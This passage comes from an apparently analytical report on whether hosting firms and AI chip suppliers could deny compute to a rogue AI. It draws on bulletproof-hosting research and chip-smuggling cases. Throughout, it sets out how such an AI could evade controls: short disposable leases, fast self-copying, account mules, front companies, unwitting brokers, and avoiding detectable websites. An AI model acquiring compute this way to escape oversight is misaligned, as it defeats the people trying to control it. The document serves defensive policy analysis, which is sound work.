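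Possessing a category 3 radioactive source without a licence is illegal, so even a second-hand buyer needs one. But most domestic buyers can own a processor or rent a server without permission, so a seller that refuses them risks losing trade, as the DNA firms feared they would. Licensing only the first buyer would do little if that buyer could resell the chips freely. Hidden buyers of export-controlled chips already use intermediaries, so every later owner would need a licence too, as with radioactive material.

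The NRC inspects a new licensee within 12 months, usually sooner, and until then a mistaken licence may go unnoticed. A cloud host, which keeps control of its equipment, could re-examine a new customer after a week and, if it found a problem, switch off the customer's servers the same day.

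## Criminal hosting on the networks of ordinary providers

Criminals have rented servers from ordinary hosting firms for many years, and researchers have measured how much criminal activity those firms carry. These measurements show how long a supplier keeps serving a customer it would have refused, which the test purchases could not. They also show how much bulletproof hosts depend on ordinary firms, and so whether better checks at ordinary firms could constrain bulletproof hosts.

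### From private networks to rented ones

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. This let them ignore complaints, but it also put all their criminal customers in one place. Other firms could block all of a host's addresses without inconveniencing honest users, and the firms that carried its traffic could disconnect it.

*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) described how these hosts adapted by renting servers and blocks of addresses from ordinary providers, often as resellers, and moving their customers whenever a block got a bad reputation. Blocking the whole provider would have cut off its honest customers too, so defenders had to list bad addresses one by one.

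The team examined 30,000 addresses from a commercial blocklist over three days in July 2016. Only 50 of them (0.17%) belonged to networks with a reputation bad enough to count as bulletproof. About 80% of the 30,000 were in smaller blocks that a provider had split off from its own, and customers managed 43% of those blocks.

The 99.8% figure doesn't show how much of the harm came from suppliers that didn't know about it. The count treats every network as legitimate unless its reputation was about as bad as that of the hundred worst, so it includes providers that knew and kept quiet. Some of the listed addresses may also have belonged to honest customers whose servers criminals had hacked, and no identity check would have caught these cases.

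### Finding resellers from the outside

Address registries publish who holds each block of internet addresses. When providers pass part of a block to a customer, they generally record the transfer there. Alrwais and colleagues collected 25 snapshots of these registries, ten days apart, from December 2015 to August 2016. They combined these with blocklists and a large archive showing which website names had pointed to which addresses. For each block they calculated 14 measures, including its age, the share of its addresses in use and how quickly the website names pointing to it changed. Criminal blocks tended to be newer, with a larger share of addresses in use and faster turnover of names.

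The team then trained a program to distinguish 891 blocks that Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spammers, had linked to criminals from 818 blocks belonging to large hosting providers. In tests on blocks held back from training, the program caught 98% of the criminal ones, and only 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were legitimate.

The program did much worse on harder cases. The team had bought hosting from bulletproof services to find out where those services put their customers, and the program flagged only a third of the blocks involved. It may have missed some because it is cautious about blocks that contain both criminal and legitimate customers, since one criminal customer does not make a whole block criminal. One of the blocks belonged to Amazon.

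About half the blocks in the test were criminal, but most blocks on the internet are not, so a flag is more likely to be wrong outside the test. In each snapshot the program scanned about 192,000 blocks and flagged about 20,000. If it wrongly flagged 1.6% of innocent blocks, as it did in the test, about 2,800 of the 20,000 flagged blocks, or one in seven, would be innocent. The team checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one mistake, but that sample is too small to confirm or rule out that estimate.

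Over the whole period the program flagged 39,000 blocks on 3,200 networks, and about 50 networks held more than half of them. Some of these firms are hard to describe as unwitting. On the network with the most flagged blocks, the program flagged about half of all the blocks the firm had passed on to customers, and the team found many online reports that the firm ignored complaints. The data don't show which of the 3,200 networks were unwitting, negligent or wilfully blind. But a rule that made the worst 50 behave like the rest would have addressed much of the problem as it stood in 2016, at least until the resellers moved.

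To test how hard it was to become a reseller, the team applied to two hosting companies using a false name, a false address and a working phone number. One company confirmed the number by text message, and the other called, mostly to make a sales pitch. Both supplied servers within days, for $79 and $215 a month. Two applications are too few to estimate how often hosting companies miss false identities, but both companies were negligent in the sense used here, because asking for a passport would probably have ended the application.

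A Russian bulletproof host was more careful, asking the researchers how they had heard of it and why they didn't speak Russian. It then returned their Bitcoin payment because it suspected they were investigators. A rogue AI could write in Russian, but it might still have more trouble renting from criminal hosts than from honest ones.

Alrwais and colleagues also found that their method was slow, taking an average of 130 days to gather enough evidence on blocks it did not flag in the first snapshot. When data centres moved blocks between customers, each allocation lasted only about 121 days, so the tenant had often left before an outsider could have identified it. A provider has its own records of the customer from the first day, so it doesn't need to wait for this evidence.

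### MaxiDed's records

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studies the same trade using the internal records of MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host. Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized databases going back to January 2011. Investigators had been intercepting data from its main server for over two years, and the intercepted data matched the seized databases, so MaxiDed's operators had probably not falsified the records.

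MaxiDed ran an online shop where 14 merchants offered servers belonging to ordinary hosts, each with a list of the abuses allowed on it. MaxiDed owned no network or IP addresses itself. The customer paid in advance and saw only MaxiDed's name. The merchant then rented the server from the ordinary host and passed it on, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Both MaxiDed and the merchant knew what they were selling, but the ordinary host usually saw only another retail customer.

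Noroozian and colleagues traced the servers sold for abuse to 394 ordinary hosts. Fifteen of these supplied half of the servers, and 57 supplied 80%. Despite this concentration, they doubted that pressure on the fifteen would have worked, because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Merchants also listed 14,931 packages that openly allowed abuse, and customers bought only about a fifth of them, so MaxiDed could probably have replaced what it lost even if the fifteen had refused every merchant.

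The registry method would have missed most of this activity. The team sampled servers at 22 reputable hosts that were especially likely to keep their registry entries up to date. Only 24% of the servers had an entry showing that the host had passed its address block to a customer, and no entry named MaxiDed. Most merchants had signed up as ordinary customers rather than as resellers, so only the hosts' account records could have exposed them.

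Hosts found some of these servers, but they shut down no more than 23% in any category of abuse before the lease ended. Customers planned for the risk by adjusting the length of their leases. Those who wanted to send traffic with forged addresses, the riskiest category, typically leased for 31 days, while those who shared files leased for about three months. MaxiDed gave no refunds, so when a host shut down a server early, the customer lost the remaining days and MaxiDed lost nothing. A rogue AI could manage the same risk by taking short leases and treating every server as disposable.

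### Whether higher costs would have closed MaxiDed

MaxiDed charged less than its reputation would suggest. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if the package allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, which share a machine, the medians were $35 and $25. Over seven years MaxiDed took in $3.4 million and made a profit of about $280,000 before paying staff and rent.

Noroozian and colleagues looked for other places to intervene. Two merchants offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse, but outsiders could not have identified them. From 2015, MaxiDed found PayPal harder to use and turned increasingly to cryptocurrency. Police closed the platform, but such operations are rare and hard to repeat. The team therefore thought a modest rise in operating costs might be one of the few workable options, because the margins were so thin.

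The median prices give a rough idea of how thin the merchants' margins were. Suppose a merchant rented a server for $95 and sold it for $146. After MaxiDed's fee of $29, the merchant would keep $22 a month, or $44 over a two-month lease. If it cost $50 to get each new account past the host's identity checks, for instance by paying somebody to show a passport on a video call, the merchant would lose money on the sale. But if one account could rent ten servers, the cost would fall to $5 per server and the merchant would keep most of the profit. Identity checks would therefore have hurt MaxiDed's merchants much more if hosts had also limited how many servers a new account could rent.

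Higher costs might not have been enough, for two reasons. The median package in the riskiest category cost about three and a half times as much as one that allowed no abuse, so some customers were willing to pay more. MaxiDed's owners also owned DepFile, a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million, using servers that it got through MaxiDed and never paid for. MaxiDed recorded losses in 2017 and early 2018 but kept trading, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest that it may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business. A rogue AI that earned money elsewhere would have the same reason to keep paying for servers at a loss.

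### Funnull's accounts at Amazon and Microsoft

These studies describe the market from 2011 to 2018. A more recent case involves much larger suppliers. Funnull is a content delivery network, a service that relays a website's traffic through servers near its visitors, and its customers included a great many fake investment sites. In *Infrastructure Laundering* (January 2025), the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented over 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024 the two companies supplied nearly 40% of Funnull's network.

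Both cloud companies kept closing Funnull's accounts. Most of the addresses lasted a few weeks at most, and some only days, but new ones appeared every few weeks. Silent Push distinguishes this from bulletproof hosting, where the host resists removal. Funnull expected removal and acquired accounts faster than the companies closed them.

In a statement to Silent Push, Amazon said that it already knew of the activity and had been suspending the accounts. It said that whoever was behind the accounts had obtained them by fraud and never paid, so it had lost money. It denied deliberately ignoring the abuse. Amazon also complained that Silent Push had never reported its findings through Amazon's abuse channels, and that Amazon had first heard of the findings from a journalist. Microsoft told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it enforces its policies when it detects violations.

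The accounts may have returned because Amazon's staff had been closing them as separate frauds, without realising that they served one customer. Amazon's statement suggests this when it refers to accounts "that we now know were linked" to the activity. Funnull used account mules, people who open or acquire accounts on someone else's behalf, so no single name appeared on all of them. When Amazon closed one mule's account, Funnull could find another mule.

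Silent Push argues that the cloud companies could have made the connection. The domain names of Funnull's client websites all led, through a short chain of other domain names, to a few that Funnull controlled, and those pointed to the rented IP addresses. Anyone who looked up those few names could list every address in use. Silent Push sells tools for such lookups, so it has an interest in making the task look easy, but its researchers did compile the list from outside the cloud companies.

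Amazon was not a willing supplier, since it was losing money and closing accounts. It may be fair to call it unwitting for any single new account, but that is harder to defend for the thousandth, because by then Amazon had many closed accounts to compare and the resources to compare them. Whether it was negligent depends on whether reasonable care includes looking for links between customers as well as checking each one. An identity check at sign-up would not have revealed those links if every mule had shown a genuine passport.

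Removing accounts quickly also works better against some uses than others. Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers who send hostile traffic through cloud accounts have done their damage even if they keep an account for only an hour. An AI running on rented servers would need longer, because it would have to copy itself to each new server before doing anything useful there, though a one-terabyte model takes only about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Providers would seriously disrupt such an AI if they removed its accounts within an hour, but would hardly affect it if they took two weeks.

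### What the sanctions on Funnull changed

In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. According to *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud firms and sold them to criminals. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites that victims had reported to the FBI, and US victims reported losing over $200 million. The sanctions gave the cloud companies a legal duty to refuse Funnull's business, and the FBI published technical details at the same time that they could use to search for its addresses.

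Funnull willingly supplied the scammers, but it was also a customer of Amazon and Microsoft, which had to recognise it before they could comply with the Treasury's sanctions. Funnull made this harder by operating under other names. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) identifies several front companies that Funnull had begun to set up before the sanctions. One of them, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, although its web domain was registered in March 2025. A host that checked the registration date would have had good reason to question the company.

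By April 2026, according to Silent Push, the network was exploiting Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. It had replaced nine stable names for directing traffic with more than 175 random ones, so the lookup that had once exposed everything now exposed only part of it. Removal had become faster in at least one part of the network. The addresses behind one name lasted only about a month, whereas an Amazon address had stayed in use for seven consecutive months in 2025. But Cloudflare addresses had served another name for more than 14 months.

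Even accounts under a sanctioned name may have stayed open. After the sanctions, Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* warned that many firms might still be serving Funnull's administrator.

The sanctions apparently had some effect. Many of the network's sites began to turn away visitors from the United States, and the network shifted towards Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. This probably protected some Americans, but it moved the harm to people in other countries. The sanctions also did not cut off the network's access to American servers, and isolating an AI would depend on cutting off that kind of access.

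### Measurements from 2026

A Russian known as yalishanda, who ran one of the oldest bulletproof services, also depended on ordinary hosts. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) traced 2,240 of his customers' web domains to 179 addresses at 19 hosting providers. He disappeared from the market in late April 2026, apparently because a Moscow court had placed him under house arrest.

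In June, 1,439 of the domains were still active, and about 80% of those still used addresses that Intel 471 had linked to him. Another 84 domains had moved to Cloudflare, where their owners accepted a higher risk of detection. Somebody else may have taken over his service, or it may have kept running by itself. In either case, removing the willing supplier did not switch off servers that other firms were still providing. Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* likewise reports that the supply chain of Aeza, a sanctioned host, survived.

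Large ordinary providers also dominate counts of malicious websites. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) lists the ten addresses with the most attack domains, and eight of them belong to Cloudflare. Two had more than 230,000 domains each. But much of the web uses Cloudflare. In *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), it accounted for 40% of the address records that researchers could match to an owner, and Amazon for 17%. One would therefore expect Cloudflare to have a large share of the abuse even if it were no more careless than other providers. It also mostly relays traffic to servers elsewhere, so these counts don't show who provides the machines behind the sites.

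Other evidence from 2026 shows that willing hosts still matter. *Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting* (Johnson, 2026) followed four series of attacks for five months. The attackers varied almost everything else, but all four series kept their lure pages on the same bulletproof network. In October officials seized the web domain of Virtualine, a bulletproof host that had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments researchers had tracked that year (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). If a few willing hosts receive that much of the money, action against them may remove a sizeable part of the supply, at least until competitors replace it.

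There are many potential competitors. Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business?*, used a program to sort 1.1 million messages from criminal groups on Telegram, a messaging service. The program classed 207,244 of them as advertisements for hosting and similar services, posted under 2,010 identities. About 38% of the advertisements promised resistance to complaints or removal. Hand checks suggested that roughly a fifth of the messages classed as advertisements were something else, and one seller may use several identities, but the number of sellers is still large. Many of them may be resellers like MaxiDed's merchants.

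### Upstream checks as a constraint on willing hosts

These cases show that willing hosts can depend on ordinary providers. MaxiDed had no servers of its own, and Funnull and yalishanda both relied on firms that had not chosen to serve criminals. It is less clear that better customer checks by ordinary providers would have constrained them, because a willing host needs only some of its possible suppliers to be lax. MaxiDed had 394 hosts to choose from and most of its packages were unsold, so better screening would have made little difference to it unless nearly all of those hosts had adopted it.

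Faster removal may be more promising, since it raises the willing host's costs at every supplier that does it. Funnull held about 170 Amazon and Microsoft addresses at once in December 2024. If each lasted three weeks, Funnull had to replace about eight a day. If the companies had removed each one within a day, Funnull would have needed about 170 a day, and every replacement might have required another mule or stolen account. Software can automate the sign-ups, but somebody still has to supply the identities. Fast removal therefore works best where identities are expensive, and checks at sign-up are meant to make them more expensive.

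Whether these findings apply to a rogue AI depends partly on the equipment it needs. Much of the equipment that Funnull and yalishanda rented relayed traffic, which almost any cheap server can do. An AI needs powerful processors, and fewer firms rent those out than rent out ordinary servers. Refused customers should therefore find it harder to rent elsewhere, and upstream checks should be more effective. However, none of these studies counted the graphics processors that willing hosts own.

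Outsiders would find it harder to detect an AI renting servers than criminals doing so. Alrwais and colleagues relied on the website names that criminals pointed at rented addresses, and Silent Push traced Funnull in the same way. Criminal sites need these names so that victims can reach them. An AI that rented servers only to run its own model would not need a website, so neither method would detect it, and the host would have to recognise the customer from its own records.

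## AI chips sold to hidden buyers

Chip sellers, unlike hosts, can't withdraw what they have supplied. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI processors to China. Buyers there have still obtained them, often through companies that posed as the final customer. A rogue AI that wanted its own hardware would also have to buy through somebody else, so these cases are the closest available evidence on how chip suppliers treat such intermediaries. Much of that evidence comes from indictments and news reports that no court has tested.

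### TSMC's chips for Sophgo

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design, stopped supplying the Chinese electronics company Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. According to TechSpot, which relays a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and Sophgo gave them to TSMC. TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's chip workaround could cost Apple's chipmaker over $1 billion*.

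In autumn 2024 TechInsights, an outside research firm in Canada, took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). It also notified the US Department of Commerce. In Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US*, TSMC says it had received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor and had promptly reported it. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

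TSMC could not see what happened to the chips after delivery, but it had the complete design, which it needed to make them. Its statement shows that someone there could recognise a Huawei-like design. The quantity was also a possible warning sign. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of a company that supplies cryptocurrency-mining hardware, and TSMC could have asked who would buy millions of AI chips from such a firm.

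TSMC denies the allegation that it supplied Huawei through Sophgo, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, and TechSpot calls the supply apparently inadvertent. Nothing public suggests that TSMC chose to serve Huawei. If reasonable care includes comparing new designs with those of a large customer it had been forced to drop, TSMC was negligent; otherwise it was unwitting. Negligence seems more likely, because TSMC had the design and a reason to check it, but only its internal records could show when its staff first noticed the resemblance.

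The US has not announced an outcome of its inquiry. In April 2025, Reuters' sources thought TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in unlawful sales.

Under a US rule of November 2026, chipmakers can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, and the designer has to prove that the chip is permitted. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that TSMC responded by holding back deliveries to Chinese designers, including chips for phones, televisions and cars. The rule is too new to show whether it catches disguised orders, but it has already disrupted supplies to honest customers. Enforcement is also a problem, since in August 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the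 government to enforce an earlier rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### The property company that bought processors

Smaller buyers have used simpler disguises. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that its two owners used it to buy Nvidia processors and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Between October 2024 and January 2025, 400 Nvidia A100 processors reached China. Investigators stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 processors and the other of 50 H200 processors. They arrested four people in November 2025.

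The warning signs were that a property company was buying processors and that more than $3.89 million in wire transfers had come from China. A seller might have noticed the first, but only Janford's bank or someone Janford paid would have seen the second. A check of the beneficial owners would have correctly identified two real men living in the United States. Janford was hiding where the chips were going, so a seller needed to ask why it was buying them and look for evidence that the answer was true.

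Prosecutors charged Brian Raymond, who supplied processors through his electronics company in Alabama, as a member of the conspiracy. If the allegation is true, he was a willing supplier and no customer check would have stopped him. He may have looked like any other dealer to the firms that sold to him, but the Justice Department doesn't identify them, so it's unclear whether they were unwitting, negligent or willing.

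Janford allegedly exported 400 chips in about four months. That is a small quantity for the industry but a large one for an AI trying to survive, since 100 chips were enough for the rogue AI in the earlier model. The government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s that were never exported, but it announced no recovery of the 400 exported chips.

### A server maker's own staff

Some suppliers do check where their products go. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with deceiving the compliance team of an American server maker. The company is widely believed to be Super Micro, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Steven Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was a broker.

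The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged method:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia what to order, supposedly for its own use.
2. They and those executives prepared false records to get the orders through the server maker's internal approval.
3. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
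4. The group filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, in case anybody came to look for the real ones.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The size and speed of these orders were a warning sign, but by the time the server maker audited the customer in August 2025, the servers had already left. Before the US Department of Commerce came to inspect in December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The department hasn't disclosed what first led investigators to the group.

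Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro, which points out that it is not a defendant, has ended its relationship with all three.

If the allegations are true, a director at the supplier was a willing participant, while the compliance team was unwitting, or negligent if it relied too long on paperwork from the sales side. Better screening would have had to catch deception by colleagues who knew exactly what the screeners wanted to see. Sanctions on the whole company would also have punished the employees who were deceived and cut off honest customers, whereas prosecution targets the individuals who knew.

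A second case suggests that the problem extends beyond one firm. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over servers containing Nvidia's B300 processors. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the key figure in authorising the release of the processors. Some defendants allegedly built fake websites for the supposed buyers, and some set up a company in Japan.

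According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must visit any customer who buys more than eight high-end servers. Exactly eight servers went through Japan, the largest order that needs no visit, though this may be a coincidence. The 50 servers that went through Indonesia should have led to a visit if they were a single order.

Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with Taiwan led to the arrests of its two former employees, but Singapore had a different experience with the company.

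### Megaspeed and rented processors

A buyer in China can use processors without smuggling them if a company elsewhere buys them and rents them out over the internet. In November 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* noted a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia processors abroad. To a chip supplier, such an intermediary is a reseller, and the supplier can verify that the processors are in the right building and still not know who is using them.

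Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The US Department of Commerce began investigating it in 2024 after the department's monitoring found suspicious activity. According to the US Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement* (2026), in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation, which has not led to charges against Megaspeed.

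Singapore had started its own inquiry in February 2025. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) says the companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them to Malaysia, and police were trying to find out whether the servers had then been sent elsewhere. The police concluded they lacked evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but the investigation of the company continues. The police had also asked Super Micro for information, and the ministry says Super Micro "provided limited cooperation".

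Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It said in a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) that inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia had found no violations. Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

Some evidence is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia had also told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer processors through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually did. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two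 of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Nvidia was unwitting, negligent or wilfully blind. It stopped selling within about a month of the request for records, which a wilfully blind supplier would have been unlikely to do. But if the count missed 50,000 processors through carelessness, that suggests Nvidia did not know how much its partners were selling to one of its largest customers. The firms that supplied the November shipment are even harder to judge, because their names and what Nvidia had told them are not public. A "no sell" list works as a shared check only if every reseller applies it.

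The two governments' statements concern where the servers went, and neither identifies the customers who rented processing time from Megaspeed. Someone looking for a rogue AI would need to know who those customers were.

### Serial numbers and site visits

A serial number can expose a diverted machine long after its sale. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that a company in Shanghai had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors as security for a $14 million loan. The loan documents gave the rack's serial number, which a public warranty database linked to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack, then began checking whether it was one it had shipped to a client in Malaysia in 2025 (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found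 in China*, 2026). Gigabyte says its racks went to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). If so, Gigabyte looks unwitting, though that depends on what it knew about the client.

The method worked because the borrower had recorded the serial number for a lender. An owner with something to hide would not do that, so makers would have to require buyers to report their serial numbers at regular intervals. Even then, a serial number sticker is weak evidence, because it can be moved to an empty shell, as was done with a hair dryer in the Super Micro case.

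Site visits have a mixed record, as they did in GAO's tests of radioactive material. The replicas would have been useless against an inspector who switched on a few servers, since none of them worked. If a share f of the servers are fake and the inspector tests k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If half the servers are fake, testing five gives a 97% chance of finding a fake. If a tenth are fake, testing 22 gives a 90% chance. Inspectors therefore don't need to test thousands of servers, but they need to choose the sample themselves and connect the machines to power, which a rented warehouse may not be able to supply. They also need the right to enter. The US inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. The dispute over Nvidia's visits to data centres shows why a regulator might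 want proof that an inspection happened.

### Location verification

A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a cryptographic key that never leaves it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2

If a server in southern Malaysia gets the signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

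Nvidia has built software that could verify where its chips are. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, customers install it themselves, and it will first be available for Blackwell processors, which have better security features for this purpose. Nvidia presents it as an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature and faults, so a smuggler would not install it. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips, but these are in data centres that Google runs, where nobody is trying to defeat the tracking. Neither example shows how many hidden chips location tracking would find.

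A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspecting facilities, accepting a company's own statement, or requiring signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. In mid-November 2026 the bill had not yet been included in the annual defence act.

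The buyer in the Super Micro case was already supplying false statements, so a rule that relied on the buyer's word would have changed nothing. Signals from the chips would have exposed the scheme soon after the servers moved, perhaps before the $510 million rush of spring 2025.

But location checks are designed to enforce a border, and a rogue AI has no particular reason to cross one. If Larkfield rented processors from an honest data centre in Malaysia, the processors would pass every location check. The checks would help mainly if the AI or its helpers moved purchased chips to an undisclosed site, or if the seller's records named who was supposed to operate the chips at their location and somebody verified that they were the ones doing so.

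### The cases nobody has found

All of these suppliers are known because something went wrong for the buyer. TechInsights bought and dismantled a product, a borrower disclosed a serial number, and investigators stopped shipments on their way out. The US government counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, but nobody knows how many schemes it missed, so the share that goes undetected can't be estimated from these cases. Nor can the proportion of suppliers who are negligent or willing, because prosecutors charge people who knew. This makes willing suppliers look more common than they are, while a careless seller may never appear in a court file. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases that came to light through records, which suggests that more can stay unnoticed until somebody looks.

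A rogue AI would probably be harder to discover in these ways. Huawei sold the processors that contained TSMC's chips, so anyone could buy one and open it. An AI that kept its hardware to run itself would have no product to sell and might never need a loan. But the buyers in these cases were people and companies with bank accounts, business partners and in some cases governments that wanted them to succeed. An AI would have to hire brokers and warehouse workers, any of whom could expose it.

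Those brokers might not know they were working for an AI. Smugglers are used to anonymous clients, and one could easily assume that an AI's order came from another Chinese company. He would be deliberately violating export controls but unwittingly supplying an AI, which he might have refused to do had he known. Prosecuting him for smuggling would also stop the AI from getting chips through him, even if investigators never identified the client.

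## What followed when hosts were sanctioned and merchant accounts closed

In 2025 the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned several bulletproof hosts, and security companies tracked what happened to the hosts' internet addresses. Between 2010 and 2012 academics had followed a similar contest over payments, as banks closed the accounts through which online shops sold counterfeit goods. The hosts were willing suppliers, while most of the banks had apparently not chosen to serve counterfeiters and acted once somebody showed them how an account was being used. Neither case involved a rogue AI, but they come closest to a before-and-after test of sanctioning hosts and closing merchant accounts.

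### Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, registered Stark Industries Solutions in London in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*, Stark was mostly a brand for their main company, PQ.Hosting, and pro-Russian hackers used its servers to flood websites with traffic. The EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025. Recorded Future, which sells data on security threats, reconstructed Stark's moves from the public registry of internet addresses.

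| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 April 2025 | Stark's Russian address blocks pass to UFO Hosting, a company registered in Russia that February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers are about to be listed |
| 13–16 May | A new Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the registry and takes over Stark's network number |
| 20 May | The EU lists Stark and the brothers |
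| 29 May | PQ.Hosting announces that it no longer exists and that everything now belongs to THE.Hosting, a brand of the Dutch company WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network number |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |

The first transfers came four weeks before the leak, so the leak can't have prompted them. The brothers may have expected sanctions by then or had another reason to separate their Russian business. The timing of the later moves closely fits a response to the leak.

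Recorded Future called the sanctions "largely ineffective" because the servers kept running and the business was soon selling under a new name. It based this judgment on registry data up to the summer of 2025, which show who holds an address but not how many customers left or what the changes cost.

WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency, although the vacancy search on its website didn't work. The Dutch authorities describe it as newly established, but the incorporation document that KrebsOnSecurity obtained dates from 2019. A provider that checked only the company's age would have found nothing wrong, but it might have become suspicious if it had asked why a recruiter needed thousands of internet addresses.

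The sanctions also missed some companies. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the EU listed PQ.Hosting, but the entries that Recorded Future reproduces cover only Stark and the brothers. Neither account of the sanctions mentions MIRhosting, the Dutch provider that KrebsOnSecurity had identified a year earlier as Stark's other main connection to the internet.

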